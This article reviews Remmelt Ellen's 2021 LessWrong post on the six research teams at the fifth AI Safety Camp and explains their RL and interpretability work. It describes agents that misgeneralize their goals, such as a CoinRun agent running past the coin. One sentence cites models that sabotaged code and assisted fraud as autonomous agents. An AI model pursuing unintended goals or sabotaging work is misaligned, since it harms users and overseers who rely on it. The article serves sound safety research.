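# Remmelt Ellen's 2021 review of the research teams at the fifth AI Safety Camp

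## What the review is and how the fifth camp worked

Remmelt Ellen, a co-organiser of AI Safety Camp, published the post "How teams went about their research at AI Safety Camp edition 5" on 28 June 2021 on LessWrong, an online forum that hosts much of the discussion of AI safety. AI safety is the study of how to keep AI systems from doing serious harm. AI Safety Camp (AISC) is a programme, begun in 2018, in which applicants form small teams and try research in that field. The post reviews what teams did at the fifth edition (AISC5), which took place online in 2021. It has an introduction of a few sentences and six summaries, which the teams wrote themselves.

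LessWrong's index page *AI Safety Camp* describes the programme as a non-profit initiative for researchers of varied skills who want to work together on an open problem in reducing AI existential risk, the risk that AI causes human extinction or something comparably final. Ellen adds in a footnote that past participants often did technical research on that risk, while others did, for example, policy research on risks of astronomical suffering (suffering on a scale far beyond anything in history). All six AISC5 teams did technical work. The programme survived several funding scares, and in November 2025 its organisers were posting about an eleventh edition.

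The review's introduction and summaries don't cover who did what, where the teams got stuck or what they would do differently, although the title suggests an account of process. Ellen gives no figures for hours worked, mentions no disputes or dropouts, and includes no participant ratings or lessons for organisers. The lack of ratings reflects a policy from the camp's early days. The organisers discussed evaluating participants so that they could recommend alumni to senior researchers, but decided against it because they thought people who felt watched would start competing with one another.

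The summaries mostly cover what each team studied, roughly how, and what it had produced by June 2021. They also include a few details about process. The team that worked on modular neural networks ran out of time before fitting its pieces together, and only some members of the team that worked on cautious learning agents planned to continue after the camp's deadline.

Ellen probably didn't mean the title to promise anything more. In September 2023 AI Safety Camp published a write-up of its eighth edition under the same title, changing only the number, and the introduction repeats most of the 2021 wording. Fourteen teams had formed that year. The organisers made one useful change by pointing readers to the teams' original proposals as well as the summaries from the end of the camp, so that anyone could compare the plan with the outcome. The 2021 review has no such proposals, so it is hard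 to tell from the review alone how far a team had moved from its first idea.

LessWrong lists the post as a six-minute read with 24 points (the forum's tally of readers' votes) and no comments. Two more detailed posts that one of the six teams published five days earlier have 63 and 73 points, and a dozen comments between them. Readers who wanted to argue about the research evidently did so there.

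### The timetable

According to Ellen's introduction to the review, the camp first connects people around the world who have not worked together before. They discuss possible topics and settle on a concrete research proposal. They then prepare as a team, still online, and do the research in intensive coworking sprints, when members set other things aside and work at the same time. The fifth camp ended with an online weekend at which every team presented its findings. Some teams had published a paper or a post by the time Ellen wrote, and most were continuing their work.

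This order has a consequence for how much one should expect of the results. The participants had to find a topic and agree on it within the camp, so the experiments had less than the full length of the camp to themselves. (From the sixth edition on, mentors proposed the problems, which moved part of that choice to an earlier date.)

Ellen says AISC5 lasted four months but does not give its start or end date, its weekly hours or the number of people admitted. LessWrong has calls for applications for several other editions, including the second camp and the virtual camps of 2022 and 2023, but none for the fifth. The closest guide is therefore the call for the sixth edition, *Applications for AI Safety Camp 2022 Now Open!* (adamShimi, 2021), which invited people to a virtual camp from January to May 2022, with one hour of work on a normal workday and seven hours on a weekend sprint day.

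The 2022 virtual edition ran for roughly five months, from early January to early June, including onboarding and the planning of next steps after the presentations. Ellen's figure of four months for 2021 may leave out those opening and closing weeks, or the fifth camp may have been shorter. Either way, the amount of research time would not differ much, since little research happened in those weeks.

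A camp project in these years took each participant about a hundred hours, or two and a half weeks of full-time work. That figure fits the pace of the sixth camp, assuming the fifth camp kept a similar one. At that pace, a participant who keeps to the schedule works 5 hours a week on workdays, plus 7 hours on each sprint day. Over four months, or about 17 weeks, the workdays come to 85 hours. Two sprint days bring the total to 99, and six bring it to 127. Five months, or about 22 weeks, come to 110 hours before any sprint days, so a hundred hours is perhaps a little low for the keenest participants. A team of five that kept pace would have worked some 500 hours in all, about a quarter of what one full-time researcher works in a year.

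### The six teams

Each team had three to five members. The last column of the table gives each project's state as its team described it in June 2021. All six teams had prepared slides for the final weekend.

| Team | Members | Outside collaborators | Question | State in June 2021 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Modularity Loss Function | Logan Smith, Viktor Rehnberg, Vlado Baca, Philip Blagoveschensky, Viktor Petukhov | Gurkenglas | Can one make a neural network more modular, and is it then easier to understand? | Unfinished; more work intended over the summer |
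| Cooperativity & Common Pool Resources | Quinn Dougherty, Ben Greenberg, Ariel Kwiatkowski | None listed | Does an open reputation system lead selfish agents to share a limited resource sustainably? | Code online; no experimental result in the summary |
| Showing Objective Robustness Failures | Jack Koch, James Le, Jacob Pfau | Lauro Langosco | Can an agent keep its skills in a new situation and yet pursue the wrong goal? | Demonstrations complete; paper out, with a workshop acceptance; two posts |
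| Multi-Objective Decision-Making | Robert Klassert, Roland Pihlakas, Ben Smith | Peter Vamplew (research mentor) | How should an agent weigh several conflicting objectives? | First tests complete; workshop talk and journal submission planned |
| Pessimistic Ask-For-Help Agents for Safe Exploration | Peter Barnett, Jamie Bernardi, Max Clarke, David Reber, Magdalena Wache | Michael Cohen (research mentor) | Can an agent learn a task without disaster if it asks for help when unsure? | Working demonstration in a small environment; code online; some members continuing |
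| Understanding RL agents using generative visualisation | Lee Sharkey, Daniel Braun, Joe Kwon, Max Chiswick | None listed | How does an agent's network produce its behaviour over time? | Early results; image quality still too low; work continuing |

The table lists the 23 people whom the teams credited as members at the end. The organisers may have admitted more, since anyone who left early could be missing from the summaries.

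Four teams had an outside collaborator. The review calls two of these collaborators, Vamplew and Cohen, "research mentors", meaning experienced researchers who advise a team without being members of it. Both teams started from their mentor's earlier work. Klassert, Pihlakas and Smith compared their method with one that Vamplew and colleagues had described in 2021, and the Pessimistic Ask-For-Help team set out to make a practical version of a design that Cohen and Marcus Hutter had proposed in 2020. In the latter project, "mentor" also refers to a part of the experiment, a safe source of advice that the learning agent can consult before it acts.

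How far a reader can check each summary depends on what the team attached to it. The paper on objective robustness failures lets a reader examine the experiments in full, and the common-pool and ask-for-help teams published code that others could run. For the other three projects, the review offers a description and a set of slides, so a reader has to trust the team's account. This matters most for the multi-objective team, which reports that its method did better than the state of the art in one test environment but gives no figures for the margin.

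### Agents, rewards and neural networks

All six projects come from machine learning, in which a program improves at a task through data or experience without a person writing out the rules. Most of these programs are neural networks, which consist of many small units, called neurons, arranged in layers. Each neuron takes in numbers from the previous layer, multiplies each by a weight, adds the results and passes the sum through a simple function to the next layer. Training gradually adjusts the weights until the outputs score well on some measure. Nobody chooses the final weights by hand, and it is hard to tell from them what the network has learned. The modularity and visualisation teams both worked on this problem.

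Reinforcement learning (RL) means training an agent by trial and error to collect as much reward as possible from its environment. The agent is the program that makes the choices, and the environment is everything it acts on, usually a simulation or a game. In one standard exercise, which the ask-for-help team planned to take up next, the agent balances an upright pole on a cart. At each step it receives the position and speed of the cart and the angle of the pole, then pushes the cart left or right. It earns a reward of 1 for every step on which the pole stays up. The agent's policy is its rule for choosing actions, which gives the probability of each action in each situation.

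Since an action can pay off late, the agent aims at the sum of its rewards over time, not at the next one alone. With rewards *r*₀, *r*₁, *r*₂ and so on, this sum, the return, is usually

*G* = *r*₀ + γ*r*₁ + γ²*r*₂ + …

where the discount factor γ is a number between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. With γ = 0.99, an agent that drops the pole after ten steps has a return of about 9.6, and one that balances it for ever has a return of 100. Many methods have the agent estimate, for each situation and each action, the return it can expect if it takes that action and follows its policy from then on. This estimate is the Q-value of the action. An agent that always takes the action with the highest Q-value does well if its estimates are good. Early in training they are bad, and the agent has to try things in order to improve them. In a simulation a dropped pole costs nothing. In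 a setting where some mistakes are irreversible, learning by trying things is itself the danger, and this was the ask-for-help team's starting point.

Reward is also only a stand-in for what the designer wants. The designer sees the agent collect reward in training and infers that it has learned the intended task. Testing the agent under conditions that closely resemble training shows little more than that the training worked. When the conditions differ, which researchers call testing "out of distribution", two kinds of failure can appear. The agent may lose its skill, as when a cart that learned to balance a short pole cannot balance a long one, or it may keep its skill but use it for something else. Suppose a delivery robot trains only in buildings where the kitchen is at the end of the corridor. It earns full reward whether it has learned to find kitchens or to drive to the ends of corridors,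 and the designer can only tell which by testing it with the kitchen somewhere else.

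## Three teams that produced working demonstrations

### An agent that runs past the coin

Jack Koch, James Le and Jacob Pfau, with outside collaborator Lauro Langosco, used a video game to run a test like the one with the delivery robot. They were looking for an objective robustness failure, in which a skilled agent pursues the wrong goal. People concerned about AI risk had discussed this possibility since at least 2016, but nobody had demonstrated it in deep RL (RL with neural networks).

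Their best-known demonstration uses CoinRun, a game that *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2018) introduced to test how well agents cope with unfamiliar levels. A character starts at the far left of a level and has to get past obstacles and enemies to a single coin at the far right. A collision kills the character, and a level lasts at most 1,000 steps. Only the coin earns a reward. A program generates the levels, so designers can train an agent on as many as they like.

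In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained an agent on 100,000 levels for 200 million steps, always with the coin against the wall at the right-hand end. Then they moved the coin to a random spot that the agent could reach. The agent still dodged the obstacles competently, but generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level. As with the robot, both goals, here getting the coin and reaching the end, had earned the same reward in training.

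In this game, the agent missed the coin far less often in the test when just 2% of the training levels had a randomly placed coin. adamShimi, who wrote the call for the sixth camp, put the drop at about two thirds in a comment on the team's forum post, *Empirical Observations of Objective Robustness Failures* (jbkjr and Langosco, 2021; jbkjr is Koch's user name). He also noticed that agents died or got stuck more often as random coins became more common. He guessed that an agent learns from a few random-coin levels that running right is not enough before it has the skill to do anything better.

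*Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), by Rohin Shah and colleagues, replicated the result and found a similar remedy. An agent trained with coins anywhere in the last fifth of the level could find them anywhere in the level. The original 100,000 levels differed in almost everything except the coin's position. A designer can see this in CoinRun, but a more complex task may contain many such regularities, and the designer may notice one only after the agent has gone wrong. *CoinRun* (2023), a paper named after the game, reports a method that does not need varied coin positions in training. Its agent kept learning in the altered levels, without any reward information there, and came to pursue the coin.

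The team also looked inside the agent. Its network has two outputs, an actor that chooses the next move and a critic that estimates how much reward is still to come. Training uses the critic's estimate to improve the actor. Across 950 images from the game, the estimate was much higher at the end of a level than elsewhere, and the presence of a coin made no discernible difference. The researchers then made the end wall permeable. The critic's estimate peaked just before the wall, so an agent that followed it would have stopped there, but the agent went through all 114 times it reached the wall. The actor had learned to go right, even though the critic had learned to value the wall. This is firmer evidence than the team's 2021 post offered. Jacob Hilton, who had helped with the tools for that earlier analysis, commented that the analysis mixed two slightly different versions of the game, although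 he had "no doubt" that the agent was trying to reach the end of the level.

Three more experiments produced different kinds of mistake. An agent that had always found cheese in the top right corner of a maze still went there when the cheese was elsewhere. Another, trained to reach a yellow diagonal line, chose a yellow gem over a red line 89% of the time. This is a weaker example, because the training didn't establish whether colour or shape mattered. In the last experiment, the agent earned its reward by opening chests, each of which used up a key. During training there were twice as many chests as keys. When the proportions were reversed, the agent went out of its way to collect every key before opening the last chest, although half the keys were useless.

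Work on the project continued well after the camp. Lee Sharkey, who belonged to the visualisation team, had conceived the CoinRun demonstration. David Krueger, a Cambridge researcher, joined after the first public version and proposed a formal definition of the failure. It compares two explanations of a recorded path τ. On one, an agent pursuing some reward *R* produced the path, which has probability

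*p*agt(τ) = Σ *p*(τ | *R*) η(*R*),

where η(*R*) is the prior weight of each possible reward. On the other, a "device", a fixed rule without a goal, produced it, and a similar sum over rules gives *p*dev(τ). An agent's goal has misgeneralized if it earns little reward in the test and *p*agt is on average the larger of the two. Laurent Orseau of DeepMind checked this on paths in a small grid. A path to the goal's old position counted as an agent's with probability 0.9999, and one that imitated a lost policy with probability 0.07. The researchers had constructed these paths by hand-written rules, however, and they warn that the sums quickly become intractable in larger environments.

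### From objective robustness to goal misgeneralization

The team replaced its term after about a year. *Objective Robustness in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, by Langosco di Langosco and Sharkey, presented the project in 2021 at a workshop of ICML, a leading machine learning conference. The full paper, at the main conference in 2022, uses "goal misgeneralization", which Shah had proposed. Langosco and colleagues wanted a single term for the phenomenon and wanted to avoid confusion with reward misspecification, in which the designer writes down the wrong reward and the agent scores well on it. The CoinRun agent's reward was specified correctly, but the agent scored badly on it.

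The term "objective robustness" had also fitted awkwardly with related terms. Some people already called this problem "inner misalignment", but others reserved that phrase for mesa-optimisation, in which a trained network itself searches for actions that serve an internal goal. The team avoided the phrase so that nobody would think they had demonstrated mesa-optimisation. *Re-Define Intent Alignment?*, a forum post on how to divide up the alignment problem, notes that objective robustness disappears from one such division and fits better in another, which starts from how a model generalizes.

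A harder objection is that the agent never learned the skill of finding coins, which would make this an ordinary loss of capability. The team conceded that the line between skill and goal is blurred but thought their own reading more natural. They are probably right, because the agent could cross levels it had never seen, so it had plainly learned something general.

Researchers now study unwanted behaviour in far more capable systems, where its cause is harder to establish. *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) describes advanced models that sabotaged code and assisted fraud while acting as autonomous agents. Goal misgeneralization is one possible explanation, but researchers have no test for it in these models as simple as moving a coin.

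### Three ways to weigh two objectives

The CoinRun experiments are based on the assumption that the designer has written the right reward. Robert Klassert, Roland Pihlakas and Ben Smith, mentored by Peter Vamplew, worked on how to write one when the designer has several conflicting goals.

The simplest rule is to add up the scores, which lets a large gain on one objective pay for serious harm on another. Vamplew and colleagues had instead ranked the objectives and set a threshold. Their agent first brings its safety score up to the threshold, and only then collects as much reward for its task as it can. The team wanted something between the two. Their "split-function exp-log" rule transforms each score *x* before adding:

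*f*(*x*) = ln(*x* + 1) if *x* > 0, and *f*(*x*) = 1 − e^(−*x*) otherwise.

Each additional unit of gain counts for less than the last, while each additional unit of loss counts for more. The slope is the same on both sides of zero, so a very small loss counts about as much as an equally small gain. The team calls this a soft maximin. A strict maximin rule depends only on the worst score, whereas this one depends on all the scores but gives bad ones extra weight.

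In an invented example, a robot can clear a table in three ways. It gets one score for speed and another for safety, and the safety threshold is 0.

| Way of working | Speed | Safety | Sum | Meets threshold? | Exp-log total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Careful | 3 | 0 | 3 | Yes | 1.39 |
| Brisk | 9 | −0.1 | 8.9 | No | 2.20 |
| Reckless | 12 | −2 | 10 | No | −3.82 |

Adding the scores favours the reckless way, while the threshold method favours the careful one. Under the exp-log rule the brisk way wins, because ln 10 is 2.30 and the small safety loss subtracts only 0.11. The reckless way gets 2.56 for speed but loses 6.39 for safety. With a threshold of −0.5, the brisk way would also have passed, so the ranking method depends on where the designer sets the threshold. The exp-log rule similarly depends on the units. If the safety scores were ten times larger, the brisk way would total only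 0.58 and the careful way would win.

*Using soft maximin for risk averse multi-objective decision-making* (Smith, Klassert and Pihlakas, 2022) gives the figures that were missing from the 2021 summary. The researchers' clearest success was in BreakableBottles, where an agent carries two bottles from one end of a five-square corridor to the other. It can carry both at once, but then at each square in between it has a 10% chance of dropping one, which breaks. Each delivery earns 25 points and each step deducts one. A separate safety score falls when a bottle lies on the floor. The researchers judged the agents by a measure the agents never received, which also deducts 50 points for each bottle left on the floor at the end.

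The exp-log agent averaged 6.54 over 5,000 rounds of learning and 100 repetitions, the threshold agent 1.81 and the adding agent 1.48. After learning, the exp-log and threshold agents both scored 36. Carrying the bottles one at a time gives this score, since two pick-ups and three crossings of four steps each take 14 steps, and 50 − 14 is 36. The adding agent ended at 27.42, which is consistent with carrying both at once and sometimes breaking one.

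The new rule therefore sped up learning in this game but did not improve final behaviour over Vamplew's. Faster learning matters when an agent has to learn in the real world and its early mistakes do harm. The threshold agent sometimes stalled from about round 2,000 to round 4,000 because, while it was still exploring, any action that would finish the task carried too much risk of breakage. To check that smoothness explained the difference, the team rounded the safety values before applying the exp-log rule. The coarser the rounding, the worse the agent did, and its learning score fell from 6.61 to 1.39.

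The results in the other three games were mixed. The exp-log agent learned somewhat better than the threshold agent in two of them, but in one of those two the adding agent did better still. In Sokoban, where the quick way to the goal pushes a box irreversibly into a corner, the exp-log agent finished with an average of 4.36, against 40 for the threshold agent. That is exactly the average 100 runs would produce if 19 scored 40 and the other 81 scored −4, the adding agent's score. The paper's abstract mentions "the same optimal performance after learning", which does not hold for this game. The exp-log agent was also not reliably better when the researchers changed the scale of the safety score. In BreakableBottles, it learned worse than the threshold agent when they multiplied that score by 100.

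Ellen reported in *How teams went about their research at AI Safety Camp* that the team planned to give a workshop talk and submit a paper to a journal. *Soft maximin approaches to Multi-Objective Decision-making for encoding human intuitive values* (Smith, Klassert and Pihlakas, 2021) was the workshop paper, and the longer paper then appeared in *Autonomous Agents and Multi-Agent Systems*.

### Caution and asking for help

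In the review, the multi-objective team also suggested that paralysis could be useful, because an agent whose objectives conflict could stop and ask a human what to do. Peter Barnett, Jamie Bernardi, Max Clarke, David Reber and Magdalena Wache centred their project on asking for help, with Michael Cohen as mentor.

They started from an agent design in Cohen and Hutter (2020), *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*. The agent keeps a large set of world-models, each a hypothesis about how its surroundings respond to its actions, and updates their probabilities as it learns. It then selects the most probable models until their combined probability reaches a fixed threshold β, say 95%. For each possible policy, it calculates the expected reward in the worst of those models, and it follows the policy for which this reward is highest. A higher β adds less probable models and makes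 the agent more cautious.

Such an agent would hardly ever try anything new, so Cohen and Hutter gave it a mentor, either a human or a policy already known to be safe. At each step the agent estimates how well the mentor would do. If that estimate exceeds its own worst-case value by more than a random margin, it lets the mentor choose the action. Cohen and Hutter proved that the agent eventually does at least as well as the mentor and that the probability of asking the mentor falls towards zero. They also proved that, with β high enough, the agent will very probably never cause a kind of event that has not happened before, even if its designers cannot list the disasters they fear. These proofs assume that the agent's set of models contains the true one.

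The drawback is the amount of computation the agent needs. The set of models may be infinite, and each model may depend on everything that has happened so far, so the agent cannot assume that a situation is the same as an earlier one it resembles. It has to score every model against its whole history and then search for the policy with the best worst-case outcome. The authors present the agent as an idealisation and hope that tractable approximations will keep its properties.

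The team's approximation, distributional Q-learning, drops the world-models. Instead of the single Q-value that ordinary Q-learning keeps for each action in each situation, the agent keeps a distribution over what that value might be. It acts on a low quantile of this distribution, the value below which a fraction *i* of the distribution lies, with *i* less than 0.5. When the agent knows little about an action, the distribution is wide, so the low quantile is far below the middle. As evidence comes in, the distribution narrows and the quantile rises towards the middle.

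Consider an invented example with *i* = 0.05 and bell-shaped distributions, so that the quantile is 1.645 standard deviations below the mean. An agent can take a long path, with a mean Q-value of 6 and a standard deviation of 2, or a short cut along a cliff, with a mean of 8 and a standard deviation of 4. An agent that compared means would take the short cut. The cautious agent compares the low quantiles, which are 2.7 for the path and 1.4 for the short cut, and prefers the path. Suppose it also expects the mentor to achieve 6, and uses Cohen and Hutter's rule with a random margin between 0 and 2. The mentor's expected value is 3.3 above the path's quantile, which is more than any such margin, so the agent asks for help. Once experience has reduced the path's standard deviation to 0.2, the quantile is 5.7 and the agent asks only about one time in six. It still avoids the short cut, and may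 never learn whether it was safe unless the mentor takes it.

The team tested the method in a small grid with random elements and cliffs around the edge, where stepping off permanently ended all reward. The mentor moved at random but never stepped off a cliff. According to the review, the agent came to outperform the mentor, stopped asking for help and never fell. This shows the method working as intended, although a random mentor is not hard to beat and the summary doesn't include the number of runs.

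Their next target was to balance the pole on the cart without ever dropping it. The cart's position and speed vary continuously, so a table with one entry per situation no longer works and a network has to estimate the quantile. The team's code repository, *Pessimistic Agents*, lists the table version as done, the version for continuous environments as work in progress, and a faithful implementation of Cohen and Hutter's agent as on hold.

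Evan Hubinger had doubted that the step to neural networks would succeed. He was a guest manager at the Long-Term Future Fund when it gave Reber $3,273 to extend Cohen and Hutter's work, and he explained the decision in the fund's May 2021 grant report. He suspected that the guarantees were "likely to break in a fundamental way when applied to deep learning" because, in his view, the designers' choices of data, environment and measure of success don't really determine what sort of agent comes out of training. He backed the grant anyway, mainly because of Cohen's record and because he expected Reber to learn from the project and go on to theoretical work that Hubinger found more promising, and to a lesser extent because the grant was small.

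The grid experiment can't resolve Hubinger's worry, because its agent used a table instead of a neural network. The CoinRun results give the worry some support, because the critic there was a neural network and it assigned a high value to the end wall with or without a coin. If a network that estimates low quantiles made the same kind of error, it could rate an unfamiliar action as safe, and the agent would not ask for help.

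Trinh, Danesh and colleagues (2024) later brought the two problems together in *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor*, which studied whether asking for help can protect an agent that has learned the wrong goal. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (2025) makes a theoretical case for agents that recognise their own uncertainty and ask a mentor for help. It argues that algorithms that try every possible behaviour cannot guarantee safety when mistakes are permanent.

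## Three teams with unfinished work or no effect

### Ten agents and one supply of apples

Quinn Dougherty, Ben Greenberg and Ariel Kwiatkowski also had agents learn on a grid, but with ten agents competing for the same reward. They studied common pool resources, which are limited resources that many can use and no one fully controls. In a fishery, for instance, anyone who holds back leaves fish for others to catch. So everyone fishes hard, the stock can't recover, and they all end up with fewer fish. Economists call this the tragedy of the commons.

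The team wanted to know whether a public record of each agent's behaviour could prevent overharvesting. In their June summary in Ellen's review, they claimed that a reputation system "can incentivize agents to harvest resources more sustainably". Dougherty, Greenberg and Kwiatkowski did not report the experimental result until September, in a retrospective that also described how they had spent their time at the camp.

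They ran their experiment in a copy of Harvest, a game that Perolat, Beattie and colleagues introduced at DeepMind in *A multi-agent reinforcement learning model of common-pool resource appropriation* (2017). An agent earns reward by stepping onto a cell that holds an apple. The apple can grow back, and is more likely to when there are more apples nearby. Once a patch is bare, nothing grows there for the rest of the round, which lasts at most 1,000 steps. Suppose an apple left on its cell adds an average of five apples to the later harvest, which ten agents share equally. An agent that leaves the apple gives up one apple and gets back only half an apple, even though the group gets five. An agent alone on the map would keep all five, and Perolat and colleagues found that a single agent did learn to harvest sustainably.

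Agents can also fire a wide "tagging beam", which removes any rival it hits from the game for 25 steps. Tagging doesn't directly change either agent's reward, but the tagged agent can't pick apples while it is out, and the other has spent time chasing and aiming.

In the original experiments, the groups went through three phases. At first the agents moved at random, and apples stayed plentiful. After about 900 rounds they had become so good at picking that they stripped the map, in one recorded round by about the 500th step. At the low point they collected less than half as many apples as when they had moved at random. The harvest recovered from about round 1,500, because the agents had learned to tag one another. Some agents were then always out of the game, so fewer were picking at any one time and the apples had time to grow back. When the researchers disabled tagging, the agents harvested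 much less sustainably.

Dougherty and colleagues thought this an alarming way to save a resource, since the beam stands for violence. They hoped that agents would cooperate peacefully and tag only those likely to overharvest. To make that possible, they gave every agent a reputation score, which other agents could see whenever it came into view. The score followed two rules:

- **Depletion:** an agent's score fell when it picked an apple and rose when it passed near one without picking it. The change was larger for isolated apples, because a patch that loses its last few may never recover.
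- **Aggression:** an agent's score fell when it tagged another agent.

The score had no direct effect on reward, so an agent would have a reason to protect its reputation only if others learned to treat it worse when its score was low. An earlier model by Zhu and Kirley had rewarded agents partly for keeping the resource healthy. The team considered something similar but decided it was unrealistic, because outsiders can seldom change what people who share a fishery want.

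The team trained groups of ten agents, each maximising its own reward, under three conditions: with neither tagging nor reputation, with tagging only, and with both. Adding reputation to tagging slightly reduced the rate of tagging. It had a negligible effect on total reward, on equality (measured by the Gini coefficient, a standard index of inequality) and on sustainability (the average time step at which agents pick apples). If agents pick at a steady rate, that average is about 250 when they strip the map by step 500 and about 500 when the apples last all 1,000 steps.

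Tagging made a bigger difference than reputation did. Total rewards were higher with tagging but sustainability was lower, whereas tagging had improved both in Perolat and colleagues' experiments. The team used its own map, which may explain the difference. The length of training may also explain it, since tagging began to help in the original game only after about 1,500 rounds. The null result is harder to interpret because the team's version of the game behaved differently from the original even before the team added reputation.

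The most likely reason for the null result is that the agents never learned to use the scores. The team could not tell whether agents that readily took valuable apples got tagged more often than restrained ones. *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (2020), a survey the team cites, describes a good reputation as an asset its owner can put up as collateral. In this game an agent lost little by having a bad reputation, so a good one was worth almost nothing as collateral. The aggression rule may have made matters worse because it penalised tagging regardless of the target. An agent that tagged only overharvesters, as the team hoped, would have looked as aggressive as one that tagged at random.

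The retrospective's abstract doesn't reflect any of this. It still states that the system "promotes multi-agent cooperation", much as the June summary did, so someone who read only the abstract would think the experiment had worked.

### Where the months went

Dougherty and colleagues say their difficulties came from writing their own version of Harvest, which took several months, "the bulk of the AISC5 program". They could not run any reputation experiments until it worked, and by then the final presentations were close. When the first results showed no change in total reward, they had little time to try anything else. In retrospect, they think they could have modified DeepMind's own implementation.

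The team's three members had about 300 hours in all, roughly a hundred each, and probably spent most of them on the environment. The code is modular and others can adapt it, and the members got a lot of practice debugging a multi-agent program. This has some value for people testing their fit for research, though it did not help answer the team's research question. Koch, Langosco and colleagues avoided most of this work in the CoinRun project by adapting games from an existing collection, Procgen.

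The delay was so damaging because the whole plan depended on an assumption the team had not tested. They expected agents to discover the benefit of cooperating with cooperators and acting against defectors. For that, the agents had to differ enough for a score to be informative. The ten agents learned separately, but all in the same game and for the same kind of reward, and the team suspects that their policies ended up too similar. The team writes that they could have changed their approach if they had recognised this possible crux earlier.

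The team could have tested the assumption with a much smaller experiment. They could have written fixed rules for a few greedy agents and a few restrained ones, added a single learning agent, and checked whether it learned to tag the greedy ones more often. If it didn't, even with such a large difference between the two groups, ten agents learning at once were unlikely to do better. The experiment would still have required a working game, but a small, crude one might have been enough.

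One reader asked under the post which general changes of procedure would have led to a better outcome and which procedures the team would keep. The comment has no reply. The retrospective partly answers the question by recommending reusing existing code and finding the crux early, but it doesn't explain how the three members divided the work or made decisions. Another reader asked whether players got their reputations automatically and suggested having a program learn how to assign them. Greenberg, under the user name bengr, replied that the rules, which updated the scores at every time step, were "all hardcoded".

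Reputation can have a large effect in a different design. In *Reputation as a Solution to Cooperation Collapse in LLM-based MASs* (multi-agent systems), Ren, Fu and colleagues (2025) studied groups of 20 agents that ran on the language model GPT-4o mini. The agents met in pairs, described one another's conduct in words, scored it, passed on gossip and decided whom to deal with again. They played a repeated prisoner's dilemma, where each player gains by betraying the other but both do better if neither does. By the end, they cooperated 93% of the time, compared with 9% without the reputation system. Two other games gave similar results. Gossip contributed little, since the rate was still 90% without it.

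These agents had much less to learn than the camp's agents. Their instructions told them to judge one another and decide whether to keep each connection, so an agent with a bad reputation could quickly lose its partners. Some were prosocial and others selfish from the start, a difference the camp's agents may have lacked. Language models are also trained on a lot of human writing about trust and betrayal, whereas the camp's agents had to learn what a score meant from the apples they collected.

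### Sorting neurons into groups

Logan Smith, Viktor Rehnberg, Vlado Baca, Philip Blagoveschensky and Viktor Petukhov also ran out of time, but left less of a record. They wanted to find groups of neurons with separate functions in trained networks and, as the project's name, Modularity Loss Function, suggests, to train networks to form such groups. A researcher could then study one group at a time before working out how the groups fit together.

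To sort neurons into groups, one needs a measure of how alike two of them are. The team tried three. Coactivation measures whether two neurons are active at the same time. The second measure uses the Jacobian, a table of how strongly one set of quantities in the network responds to small changes in another, and counts two neurons as similar if their entries are correlated. Mutual information measures how much one learns about one neuron's activity by observing the other's:

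*I*(*X*; *Y*) = Σ *p*(*x*, *y*) log₂ [*p*(*x*, *y*) / (*p*(*x*) *p*(*y*))].

The choice of measure can affect which neurons a method groups together. Suppose one neuron takes the values −1, 0 and 1 equally often, and a second always takes the square of the first. Their correlation is zero because the second is equally high when the first is −1 or 1. Their mutual information is 0.92 bits because the first value determines the second. A method based on correlation would treat the two as unrelated, while one based on mutual information would tend to group them.

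The team fed these measures into spectral clustering, a method that treats neurons as points joined by links of varying strength and divides them into groups so that strong links mostly stay within a group. In April 2021, CHAI (2021), a research centre at the University of California, Berkeley, announced a paper on similar work, in which Daniel Filan and colleagues grouped neurons by the connections between them. They found that many trained networks divide more cleanly than random networks with the same distribution of weights, and explored ways of training networks to divide even more cleanly.

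The camp team pointed out that dividing a network cleanly into groups of neurons doesn't necessarily make it easier to understand. The neurons in a group may work closely together on something people have no name for, or on several unrelated things at once. The team therefore investigated two further tests. In the first, a researcher masks parts of the network and checks which tasks suffer. Masking a real module should damage some tasks and leave others intact. In the second, the researcher uses Google's Dream technique to generate images that strongly activate a group, and compares them with images generated from an equal number of neurons that don't form a module. This control is needed because any set of neurons will produce some image, and people are good at finding meaning in pictures.

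The team seems to have published nothing on the project after the camp. *Studying Cross-cluster Modularity in Neural Networks* (2025) has since given some support to its caution. The paper trained networks to be more modular and found that their groups were no more specialised by task than before, though the circuits, the parts of the network needed for a given task, were smaller. Smaller circuits could still help researchers by leaving them less to examine for each task, but the networks did not have one group for each function.

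### Following an agent through a simulated game

Lee Sharkey, Daniel Braun, Joe Kwon and Max Chiswick also wanted to know what goes on inside a network, in their case one that controls an agent. Researchers who study image classifiers often use feature visualisation. They pick a neuron, calculate how its activity would respond to a small change in each pixel, change the image slightly to raise the activity, and repeat. The final image gives an idea of what the neuron detects. They can calculate the neuron's response because every step from pixels to neuron is differentiable.

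An agent breaks this chain, because its actions change what it sees next. Let *x*₁ and *x*₂ be two successive images from a game, *a*₁ the action the agent takes after the first, and *n*₂ the activity of one of its neurons after the second. Along the path that leads through the game, the effect of the first image on the neuron is

∂*n*₂/∂*x*₁ = (∂*n*₂/∂*x*₂) · (∂*x*₂/∂*a*₁) · (∂*a*₁/∂*x*₁).

The agent's network supplies the first and last factors. The middle factor describes how the next image depends on the action, and an ordinary game program offers no way to calculate it. Rupprecht and colleagues had earlier produced single images that excite an agent's neurons, but a single image can't show how an agent coordinates its actions over time or uses its surroundings as a kind of memory, as a person does by leaving a light on as a reminder.

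The team therefore replaced the game with a neural network that imitates it. They used a variational autoencoder, a pair of networks in which one compresses data, here sequences of play from CoinRun, into a short list of numbers and the other reconstructs the data from that list. The reconstructing network contained the agent and a simulator of the game, so each of the agent's actions determined the next simulated image, and that image determined its next action. The team could now calculate every factor in the equation, and could then adjust the list of numbers until the simulator produced a sequence that, for example, made a chosen neuron as active as possible at a chosen moment.

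For *Understanding RL agents using generative visualization*, Chiswick, Braun and colleagues generated several kinds of sequence, which they described in their slides for the final weekend. In some, the agent's estimate of its future reward was very high or very low. In others, it rose or fell between the first half and the second, which could help a researcher find the moments when an agent's prospects suddenly worsen. They also searched for sequences in which the agent took a particular series of actions.

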